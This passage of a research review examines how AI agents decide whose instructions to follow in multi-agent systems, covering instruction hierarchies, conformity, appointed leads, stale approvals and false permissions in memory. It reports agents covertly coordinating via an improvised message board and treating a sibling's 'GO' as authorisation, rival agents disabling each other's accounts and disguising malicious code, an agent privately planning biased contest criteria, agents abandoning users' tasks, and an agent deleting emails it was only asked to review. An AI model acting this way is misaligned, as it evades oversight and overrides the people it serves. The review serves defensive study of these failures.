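In the example above, "Delete the recordings folder" sounds like a user, so a model that goes by style may give it a user's authority despite the tool marker. The report could also resemble the agent's own reasoning, especially if the same model wrote both. Ye and colleagues found that text written to imitate a model's reasoning scored 79% as reasoning, while the model's real reasoning scored 68%. Models also followed such text about as often when its argument was absurd (60%) as when it was plausible (63%), so they seem to have barely scrutinized the argument. The texts in the study were planted, unlike honest reports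 from subagents, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the writer's intentions. It could also explain how an agent comes to treat one of its own old notes as a decision.

Position also matters. Text registered less strongly as a system message the later it appeared, and adding system markers made no difference. A harness that inserts a correction late in a long conversation therefore can't rely on the marker to give the correction the operator's authority.

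The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. A linear probe could also miss information about the marker, because it finds only one kind of pattern. Style can't be the whole explanation. In Mavali and colleagues' terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 usually carried out irrelevant directives even though they matched the style of the surrounding file, not a user's.

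Ye and colleagues conclude that models misidentify who is speaking. That does not easily explain why Kariyappa and Suh's models sometimes identified the right instruction, gave it priority and still broke it. Both errors probably occur, and they need different remedies. A clearer marker of the speaker might help with the first, but it won't help a model that knows who is speaking and fails to act on that knowledge.

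Models also respond to signs of social standing in a message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and found that separating system from user messages did not reliably determine which instruction they followed, even in simple conflicts over formatting. Framing an instruction in terms of authority, expertise or consensus had more influence than whether it came in a system or user message. The paper suggests that models absorb these social patterns from the human writing they first learn from, before developers train them to follow roles. If so, an agent may obey a sibling agent that writes like a manager.

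### Does training as a subagent teach deference?

Developers also train models in settings where another agent's message is an order. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July incident that its frontier models learn to launch a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. A subagent presumably does well in training when it does what the agent that launched it asks, so it might learn to treat any agent's message as a task.

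OpenAI reports that some agents in training left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and that other agents found the notes and realised they could collaborate this way. It believes this arose through "generalization from training with the multi-agent collaboration tool", where working with others is useful. That would explain why agents contacted one another without permission, but not why one obeyed another. On obedience, OpenAI says its agents are "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with" and that it is building training environments to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

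Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reads OpenAI as blaming subagent training for both the communication and the deference. OpenAI's two published accounts link that training to the communication, but not to the deference. Anderson's explanation is still plausible, since a model that learns to cooperate with agents in general could easily learn to accept their instructions too. Some transcripts fit it, such as the one in which an agent treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

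The rival explanation is that the agents were already inclined to act this way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents came across other agents while looking for a way to cheat. An agent that follows another's plan because the plan serves its own goal isn't deferring. OpenAI's data also fit this explanation, since agents were more likely to use the message board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason. But agents that worked longer also had more time to find the board, so the pattern doesn't rule out deference.

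Training may also have directly rewarded agents for using message boards. OpenAI trained the model that drove the attack at a time when agents already had an unintended message board, and it reports that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

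Some agents may have been trying to help. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace described agents with different tasks reasoning that helping the group could save everyone time.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the queue example. If OpenAI's agents joined in only because they wanted to cheat, agent B would not have that reason to act on A's test message. If subagent training taught them to treat agents' messages as tasks, B might well delete the records. The best evidence for deference comes from agents that acted against their own interests, such as the one that agreed to an experiment likely to make it fail its own task. Even that agent thought the group would benefit, so loyalty to the group could explain its choice just as well as obedience.

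OpenAI's accounts rest mainly on reviews of the agents' reasoning. A comparison between models with and without subagent training would be stronger evidence. Anderson suggests looking at Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 agents also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though apparently less seriously. If Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way, that would help show how readily the behaviour emerges from different training methods. Anderson would find subagent training a less worrying explanation than a general strategy that models learn because it helps them succeed.

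Whatever the training taught, context strongly affected the agents' behavior. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation, and found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The test measured break-ins, so it doesn't show whether the agents would also have become less likely to follow one another's orders.

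### When other agents agree

An agent may also change its answer because other agents agree with each other, even if none of them gives an order. Researchers call this conformity. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark for studying it in groups of language models. In later experiments, researchers often ask a model a question, show it answers that supposedly come from other models, and then let it answer again.

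*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) told models that several peers unanimously preferred a different answer. Models that abandoned a correct answer mostly switched to the one the peers had named rather than to another option. The peers therefore influenced which answer the models chose, beyond making them unsure of their own.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested conformity in four open models using seven sets of questions. Agreement among simulated peers misled models that had been right much more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong. The researchers recommend that systems verify what other agents report before combining their answers.

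However, making a model more resistant to its peers' errors can also make it less likely to accept their corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measured how often models kept a right answer when their peers were wrong, and how often they accepted a right answer after making a mistake themselves. Methods for reducing conformity showed a trade-off between the two, much like the trade-off that defences against prompt injection showed in Mavali and colleagues' tasks.

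*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that peers' social identity systematically affected how much models conformed to them and, as its title indicates, that models trusted their own group more. If this extends to copies of the same model, an orchestrator and its subagents may be especially likely to believe one another.

These experiments measure which answers a model accepts, not whose orders it follows, so they apply most directly to the factual claims in a message. If three subagents reported that nobody needed the recordings, the coding agent would probably be more likely to believe it, and might then see no reason to ask the user before deleting them. Conformity explains less about the queue, where agent B read only one message and so had no majority to follow.

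## Whose instructions should an agent follow when other agents are involved?

Developers mostly answer this question with the instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources to settle conflicts between their instructions. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2024, when a typical problem was a chatbot user typing "ignore previous instructions". They ranked the operator's system message first, then the user's messages, then tool output, and trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones and ignore the rest. The usual order today is system, developer, user, tool, with no separate place for other agents. At OpenAI, system messages come from the company itself and developer messages come from whoever built the application.

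### Training a model to respect the ranking

OpenAI explained how it now trains models to prioritize higher-ranked instructions in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which introduced a set of training tasks called IH-Challenge. Each task is a short conversation in which a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it. The model writes the next message, a short Python program checks whether that message follows the rule, and training rewards the model if it does.

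OpenAI kept the tasks easy because a model can apply the ranking correctly and still fail a complicated task if the instruction is too hard. It used a program as the judge because a language model can misjudge subtle conflicts. It also designed the tasks so that no single trick, such as refusing everything, earns a high reward on all of them.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and compared it with the original. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

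| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User contradicts system message | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| User contradicts developer | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Developer contradicts system message | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The trained model also resisted malicious instructions in tool output better on two benchmarks, so training on toy conflicts carried over to more realistic ones. The lower rows show no regression on science questions, but the last two show a modest loss in chat quality, so they only partly support OpenAI's claim that capabilities did not regress.

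The main limitation of IH-Challenge for accidents is that every task contains a conflict between instructions, whereas the queue example and the subagent's advice to delete the recordings contained none. OpenAI tells its models to follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. This rule leaves open whether they should follow every instruction that doesn't conflict. A model could therefore score perfectly on IH-Challenge and still carry out agent A's test message.

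### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has fuller rules that close this gap, at least on paper. The October 2025 version gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override. Tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message rank below all of these and have "no authority".

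Having no authority is different from having the lowest rank, because the model collects possible instructions before looking for conflicts between them. It collects them from the document and from unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. An imperative in a tool result is not collected unless a higher-ranked instruction has delegated authority to it, so the subagent's "Delete the recordings folder" is information even if nothing contradicts it. An agent's own note about refunding customers has no authority either.

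OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this part of the rules in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, but they do record an October 2025 clarification that relevant tool output can sometimes have implicit authority. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to respect the project's README and relevant code comments, even if the user doesn't mention them. Mavali and colleagues' terminal tasks pose the same difficulty.

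OpenAI gives the model some guidance but leaves it to judge which instructions in tool output to follow. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. It should also consider where the text came from, since an instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the user's downloads.

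The rules on other agents mostly cover how an agent delegates to subagents. An agent may launch subagents only if its instructions authorise this. It must then make sure that they, and any subagents they launch, keep to the scope it agreed with the user, which covers permitted actions, costs and a time limit. They must also respect later changes, including an order to stop. For a message from a sibling agent, much depends on how the harness delivers it, because the user role also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Under the literal rule, a message that arrives in that role without quotation marks has the user's authority. OpenAI advises developers to wrap untrusted data in a marked block or a structured format, but whoever builds the harness has to do this.

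Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its subagents, and whatever they send back counts as ordinary input, like a document. If an agent that is not its principal gives Claude instructions, Claude should treat them as information and consider the fact that the message contains instructions when deciding what to do. Anthropic wants Claude to treat the agents it works with as colleagues, with reasonable good faith but some caution.

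The constitution also says that if an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check it before doing anything consequential.

Suppose two sibling agents work for one user. The user has asked the first to release a new version of an online shop, and the second has been changing the shop's database. Just before the release, the second agent writes to the first, "stop and run the migration first". A migration is a script that changes a database's structure, and it can be hard to undo. The message contains two orders and also implies that the new version needs a database change that nobody has made yet.

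If the harness delivers this message as tool output, it has no authority by default under OpenAI's rules. The agent can still reasonably stop, because the message is clearly relevant to the release and a short pause would do little harm. Running the migration could have serious side effects, so the agent should ask the user first unless the original request or the project's release instructions already cover it. Anthropic's rules lead to much the same behaviour. The sibling is not a principal, so the agent should look for a pending migration, hold the release if it finds one, and get permission before running the migration if its task doesn't include doing so.

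The two sets of rules diverge more if the harness delivers the sibling's message as a user message. OpenAI's rule, read literally, then gives the message the user's authority, and because a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, the agent should stop and run the migration. OpenAI also tells the model to ask before consequential actions when an instruction's origin is unclear, but this helps only if the agent notices something odd. Under Anthropic's rules, a delivery error does not make the sibling a principal. But Claude would see the same misleading label, so it may still follow the message despite the better definition.

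If the sender were an orchestrator, it would be a principal under Anthropic's rules, and the agent should normally comply. OpenAI's rules give the same result only if the developer delivers the orchestrator's messages in a role with authority or otherwise delegates authority to them.

Both documents describe how agents are meant to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its rules are partly a target and that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts them. The agent that read a sibling agent's "GO" as authorisation during the July incident broke rules that OpenAI had published nine months earlier.

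### Candidate rules and their costs

Both companies combine several simpler rules, which are easier to assess one at a time.

An agent could treat everything other agents write as information. This rule would have prevented the queue accident, because B would have learned from agent A's line only that somebody had written about deleting records. In the shop example, the agent would check the database itself and decide what the user's request required. The rule slows the agent a little, and more if it can't check. But a subagent that treated its orchestrator's assignments as mere information would do nothing, so every system that divides work needs some exception to it.

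An agent that treats a message as information still has to decide whether to believe it. Finding out whether every claim is true is often slow or impossible, so Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, propose checking whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim. They call this entitlement standing. (Wei and colleagues use the same word for the right to release an agent from a promise.) Louck and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between software packages by reading the publishers' descriptions. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a competitor has abandoned theirs. A registry can check standing by looking up who owns each package, without investigating whether the competitor has really stopped work.

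The distinction matters because agents readily believe such claims. Louck and colleagues built 72 pairs of competing packages. In each pair, they added a false sentence about the rival to one package's description. In their main test, the agent chose the package with the false sentence all 72 times. They then rewrote every description as attributed speech, so the agent could see the claim came from the competitor. The agent repeated the attribution but still reasoned from the claim, and chose that package all 72 times. The rate of such choices varied widely between models, averaging 50.7% across thirteen others. When ordinary software checked each source's standing and decided which entries needed treatment, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices.

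These sentences were deliberate deceptions and none was an order, but the idea also applies to agents that are honestly mistaken. The database agent has the authority to report that it has changed the database's structure, but not that the user has approved the migration, unless the user gave it the job of passing on approvals. The first agent should therefore check with the user that the migration was approved. The attribution failed, so harness designers can't assume that a label such as "from the database agent" will stop a model from relying on what follows.

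Standing would be too strict as a general test of what to believe. A reviewing agent's job is to make claims about other agents' code, so a system would have to grant it standing over that code, and somebody would have to decide in advance who may report on what. An agent with standing can also be wrong about its own work.

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest how hard the remaining judgment is. In one, an agent made a series of decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the liar. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts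 were split among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and the other models' groups 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. As in the conformity experiments, scepticism towards other agents may help in the first experiment but hurt in the second.

Instead, a system could name a lead and tell the other agents to follow it. Agents can then easily sort messages by whether they came from the lead. In the shop example, the agent would ignore the sibling's order and perhaps forward it. This prevents a lot of argument, but the lead's mistakes reach every agent, and urgent messages may wait while the lead is busy. Naming a lead also doesn't settle what it may order. For example, a lead responsible for the release schedule has no obvious right to order another agent to delete customer data.

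A stricter alternative is for an agent to follow an order only if it traces back, through any number of agents, to a person entitled to give it, and stays within what that person delegated. If the user had written that the database agent decides when migrations run, the first agent should have obeyed the database agent on that point and nothing else. This rule fits the definition of authority best, and it would have stopped the July agents from authorising one another. However, someone has to write the delegation beforehand. People will forget cases, and an agent that follows the rule strictly will then leave useful work undone. The rule also requires some way to verify the delegation, because any agent can write that the user has put it in charge.

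Agents can also ask when they are unsure, as Wei and colleagues' larger models mostly did once they had a policy. Asking causes delay, which may last all night if the user is asleep. Frequent questions also tire people, and OpenAI warns that asking for trivial confirmations can teach a user to approve everything automatically. A more serious weakness is that the rule works only when the agent has doubts, and the agent that wrote "GO authorization arrived!" had none. It also matters whom the agent asks. If B had asked A whether the deletion message was meant seriously, A could have cleared up the mistake. But if A had replied that it was, B would still have lacked the owner's permission.

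### A thousand agents under one lead

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports the largest published test of a named lead. Anthropic asked a team of 1,000 agents, running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 results from an earlier proof. The only organisation Anthropic gave them was a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to check with it when a task was unclear. The prompt therefore combined two of the rules above, naming a lead and asking when unsure, but the helpers were to ask another agent instead of a person.

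Each agent had its own isolated machine. The agents shared their work through a code repository and a database of instructions, tasks and notes. They used the database to claim tasks and log finished ones. A helper reading the database faced a problem similar to agent B's, because instructions and notes were stored together, although its prompt did specify who was supposed to give the instructions.

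The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first version of the proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a purpose-built platform tracking which pieces were ready to work on. The new team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

This shows that a thousand agents can work productively under one lead on a task that divides well. It doesn't show that the lead made them productive, because Anthropic changed the model and the tools at the same time and reported no comparable team without a lead. Mistaken orders could also do less harm here than in most tasks. A helper that acted on a stray note might waste hours, but Lean would reject a false proof. Each agent worked without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A team working on a customer database would have no proof checker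 to catch a mistaken deletion.

### Agents with conflicting orders

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents had valid instructions that they could not all carry out. It started three copies of the same model and asked each to rewrite the backend of the same service, on a shared machine, in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

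The agents soon noticed that something kept undoing their work, and generally assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up, and some ended in a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

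The instruction hierarchy could not have resolved this dispute, because each agent had one instruction from its user and nothing in its context that contradicted it. The users' instructions conflicted with each other, but no agent could see this until it learned what the others had been told. In the successful truces, agents learned from their rivals' messages that the rivals were following orders too, but did not treat those messages as instructions. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

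In some truces, the agents exceeded their authority. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' task and conceded the program to the winner. The agent working in Rust reasoned privately about proposing criteria that would look neutral but favour Rust. Anthropic regards these agents as having lost gracefully, and a contest is better than malware, but no user had agreed to settle the matter that way. An agent that dropped its user's instructions because the other copies had agreed to a contest made a milder version of the July agents' mistake of taking direction from one another.

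Anthropic did not run this experiment with a lead, so the results don't show whether naming one would have prevented the fighting. In another experiment, Anthropic did test a lead, with 10 to 80 agents spending 12 hours building a computer game together. One version of the prompt appointed a chief executive and told all the other agents to take assignments from it. A second prescribed the kinds of team to form, and a third told the agents to organise themselves. The choice made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases. A clear chain of command won't help agents that can't judge what makes a game enjoyable, so the result is little evidence of how a lead would affect tasks they are good at.

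### When a lead helps

A lead agent seldom emerges unless someone assigns one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers 707 runs in which copies of Qwen3.8-27B shared a forum and had no assigned roles. In 149 of them, the agents wrote at least eight instructions addressed to a named teammate. A single agent gave most of the instructions for the whole run in only five runs.

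In one of those five, a team of five agents was trying to locate a source of groundwater pollution, and each agent could submit an answer only once every two minutes. One agent took charge for about five hours. It divided the work, set rules for the team, settled disputes and at one point told a teammate to hold back. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 out of 100 while it was in charge and reached 73.05 by the end, which ranked fourth among ten comparable runs. The leadership did no obvious harm, but one run isn't enough to establish that it helped. In a typical team without roles, instructions come from several siblings, none of whom has authority, which makes it hard for an agent to know whom to follow.

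The best evidence on appointing a lead comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which tested teams of agents that shared a resource but each served a different user. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings. In every setting, the teams did worse than a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users at once. In three of the settings, the researchers also tried appointing a lead.

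In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, a lead agent helped most when agents shared a budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. Without a lead, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams 12%, while their coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. As teams grew, a larger share of the agents did nothing. The researchers then added a lead that had no jobs of its own and directed the other agents. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it only gave advice. Both versions improved the result at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight with a lead beat the coordinator.

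The researchers added a note to every user's request that named the lead, gave it the "final call on anything that affects the shared budget", and told the agent to go along with its decisions. So the agents' own users had delegated authority to the lead, but only over the budget, and the experiment tested the effect of that delegation as much as the effect of leadership. The improvement in the advisory version suggests that such a note can be enough even when agents remain technically free to ignore the lead. Further instructions to follow the allocation without arguing and to release unused reserves made almost no difference.

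This arrangement disadvantages some users more than others. The lead's instructions warned against giving every team an equal share, and the version that ranked jobs by value described a zero allocation as a normal outcome. An agent that follows such a lead may therefore have to accept that its own user gets nothing. That is defensible if the user has agreed to it, as the users in this experiment had, but it would be much harder to defend if a sibling had declared itself in charge.

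Part of the improvement may also come from the lead's goal rather than from having a leader. The lead knew to put the budget where it did the most good, whereas the coordinator was only told to do its best for everyone. The next setting supports this reading. Four agents each wanted to get a software fix accepted before a deadline, but the test machines could not handle all the fixes in time. Teams without a lead delivered 81% of the achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. When the researchers appointed a lead, told everyone the release manager's order of priority and had the lead begin by dropping the fix ranked last, both reached 97%, although with only five runs per scenario. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents once they also knew to drop the fix ranked last.

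In the third setting, a lead made little difference. Personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular wish, such as ordering only a side dish. The researchers repeated runs in which the team had ignored the wish, this time allowing only a lead to complete the order. Opus 5 teams then respected the wish in 47.4% of runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers repeated the runs unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 29.4% and 30.3%.

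Agents often placed the order before reading their messages, and a rule about whose instructions to follow can't help with a message the agent hasn't seen. Somebody had sent the wish to the ordering agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but the wish was in that agent's context in at most 67% when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues changed the ordering software so that an agent could not complete an order while it had unread messages. The wish then survived in 73.1% of the repeated runs with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5.

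The researchers tested leads only with Claude models, and they caution that shared workspaces often won't have a lead. Agents that belong to different people have no common user who could appoint one, and an agent that appoints itself has no authority. But the shared resource usually has an owner, such as the release manager in the second setting, who can tell every agent whose decisions about it to follow. In the queue example, the database's owner could have told agent B in one line who may order deletions. That would have stopped B from acting on A's test message, unless the owner had named A.

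## How can an agent tell a live instruction from a test or an old one?

An owner can specify in one line who may give an agent orders, but an order from the right person can still be out of date by the time the agent reads it. This usually happens because a system saves the text of an instruction without the circumstances that made it right.

### How an instruction outlives its purpose

A message queue holds a message until a receiver collects it, which may be days later, and nothing in the message shows what has changed since the sender wrote it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists a published security notice about such a case, in which the agent software OpenClaw ran a queued action based on an old approval after the policy had become stricter.

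Queues can also deliver a message twice, because a sender that gets no confirmation often resends it. The copies are identical, so the agent can't tell from the text that somebody has already carried out the order. Repeating "set the price to $20" does no harm, but an agent that acts on "lower the price by $5" twice takes off $10.

Coding agents save approvals so that users don't have to keep giving them. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of these agents and found that approvals could carry over into later tasks and sessions. Four of the eight turn an approval into a reusable rule. OpenCode's rule covers one exact command, Codex's covers commands that begin the same way, and Goose's covers a whole tool. These rules leave out the task the user had in mind. The paper is about how attackers exploit this, but an honest agent can misuse an old approval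 too. If a user once let an agent delete files from a temporary folder, it may no longer ask before deleting files elsewhere.

Automatic reminders keep arriving after someone has done the job. A scheduler that posts "chase the unpaid invoice" every morning will keep posting it after the customer has paid. Each copy carries that day's date, so an agent can't tell from the message's age that the instruction is out of date.

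Standing prompt files have a similar problem. Claude reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, so a line that someone added in March to work around a bug still looks like a current rule in November. Unless that person also wrote down the reason, nobody reading the file can tell when the line can be deleted.

Some standing instructions go stale because the model has changed. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, advises anyone reusing a system prompt or harness from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 to review its instructions. It suggests removing some lines from prompts and from the notes and rules that agents carry, partly to prevent a build-up of caution that leads agents to ask for approvals they don't need. Presumably some warnings written for a less careful model make the new one hesitate. The settings that control how much a model thinks can also go stale, because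 their names stay the same from one model to the next while the amount of thinking behind each name can change. Anthropic therefore tells developers to test them again.

A prompt's age is a poor guide to whether it needs changing. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, prompts written for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 as they are. But *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of its coding agent's system prompt for more advanced models.

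Developers can't always edit an old instruction once a conversation has started. Fable 5.2's API can reject a request if the developer has changed the system prompt or an earlier message, so Anthropic tells developers to put changed instructions in the newest turn. The old instruction stays in the context, and the agent has to recognise that the later one replaces it.

Summaries can lose a condition attached to an instruction. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness replaces the early part with a summary. In February 2026, such a summary left out an owner's instruction that an email agent confirm before acting. The agent deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

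### False permissions in memory

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites the email case and measures how often an agent's memory creates a permission nobody gave. In the experiments, a model called the writer reads the history of an invented organisation and keeps a memory of who may do what. Another model, the executor, later receives a request and sees only that memory. Ordinary software uses the genuine approvals to determine which requests the executor should carry out.

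In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, but later restricts this to lunches only. An accounting record then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record doesn't change what the buyer may order, but the writer copies its wording into the permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of refreshments.

Writers rarely made such mistakes when they saw the whole history at once, but made many more when they updated the memory step by step, seeing only the previous version and the newest messages. The table gives averages across procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks, with seven writers and two executors.

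| How the writer kept the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, step by step, rebuilt from the history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |
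| Structured records, step by step, with an instruction to record only what an authorised approver granted | 13.5% | 92.2% |

When a structured memory contained a false permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, it did so in 1 of 390 trials. The executors had only the memory to go on, and even a careful executor can't catch this kind of error unless it can look up the original approval.

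In procurement and finance, the writers mostly went wrong by mistaking a restatement of an old permission for a new one. In a further procurement test, the memory permitted 0.5% of unauthorised requests when there were no restatements and 17.5% when there were two. In cybersecurity, the errors usually came from updates that failed the software's checks, so the old memory stayed in force, including permissions that someone had since withdrawn.

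Writers also treated the agent's own activity log as a source of permission. When Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the log about each of the executor's decisions, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with four when the added lines were neutral. After three rounds, the share of authorised requests that executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than with neutral lines, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

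The remedies have drawbacks. One filter kept a record only if every source it cited came from someone entitled to grant permission. It reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but also reduced authorised ones from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. The instruction in the table's last row reduced unauthorised actions by more than two thirds in procurement and finance, but nearly doubled them in cybersecurity, where it made more updates fail. Rebuilding the memory worked best, but the writer had to read up to three times as much text and the benefit did not always last. In a small procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading restatement, and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild.

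None of these experiments included an attacker. The closest was a set of messages containing urgent arguments for a different action. These messages mainly led executors to carry out fewer authorised requests.

An agent may find it easier to reject a false permission when it can still see the rule the permission contradicts. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave three models software repairs that they couldn't complete without editing a protected test file, then showed them a forged permission to edit it. Claude Fable 5.1 edited the file in none of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 18, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 1 of 14. The models and tasks differ from those of Cerruti and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

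### A rollback approved on Monday

Suppose a company releases version 4.1 of its billing software on Monday, and customers can't pay. The release manager sends the deployment agent a message, "Approved: roll production back to the previous version," but the agent is offline. An engineer fixes the fault in version 4.2 on Tuesday, and version 4.3 follows on Wednesday. On Thursday, the agent comes back online and finds the message.

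Checking the sender reveals no problem, because the release manager wrote the message and has the right to order rollbacks. The manager also meant the message for this agent and for production, the system that customers use, rather than for a drill on a test copy.

The message has no expiry time for the agent to check. If the manager had written "valid for 24 hours", the agent would have discarded the message on Thursday, but partly by luck. If the engineer's fix had gone live an hour after the approval, the time limit would still have allowed a rollback on Monday evening. And if version 4.1 had still been live and broken on Thursday, the limit would have blocked a rollback that the company needed.

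Checking the current state catches the error only if the agent knows that the manager approved a rollback from version 4.1, which is no longer live. The message doesn't include that version number. On Thursday, "the previous version" means 4.2, so an agent that follows the message literally will remove version 4.3, which nobody has complained about. "Roll back from 4.1 to 4.0" would have been a better instruction, because the agent could compare 4.1 with the version that is running. If they don't match, the agent should leave version 4.3 alone and tell the manager, rather than guess which rollback the manager would want now.

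### Checking permission at the moment of action

Even a check on the current state can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Version 4.1 might still be live when the agent looks, and another agent might release 4.2 while the first is preparing the rollback. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes the change, here the deployment system, checks the permission and carries out the action in one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between.

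The service looks for a complete justification $J$ for the exact change. In the rollback example, $J$ would consist of the manager's approval, the fact that version 4.1 is live, the completion of any earlier step such as a backup, a match between the approved change and the requested one, and confirmation that nobody has cancelled the job. If $\sigma$ is the current state of the systems and $c$ is the requested change, then, slightly simplified,

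$$\text{Valid}(\sigma, c, J) = \text{Live} \wedge \text{Current} \wedge \text{Ready} \wedge \text{Bound} \wedge \text{Eligible},$$

with one condition for each part of $J$. The service makes the change only if at least one of the available justifications $\mathcal{C}$ is valid:

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C} : \text{Valid}(\sigma, c, J).$$

Every part must also come from a trusted source and belong to the same justification. Suppose that nobody withdrew Monday's approval, and that on Thursday the manager approves a rollback from version 4.3 and then withdraws that approval. If a program checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the running version, Monday's approval will pass the first check and Thursday's will pass the second, even though no live approval covers a rollback from 4.3.

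The agent can't supply any of this evidence itself, so a false permission in its memory would make no difference. If a separate service keeps the approvals, it issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the deployment system uses up when it makes the change. This helps when a message is delivered twice, although the second copy could still lead to a new reservation unless the original approval was also single-use. A reservation can also remain usable for a short time after the manager withdraws the approval.

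Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, something had changed since the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. The notices show that the problem occurs in real products, but 13 of them concern a single product, so they can't show how common it is.

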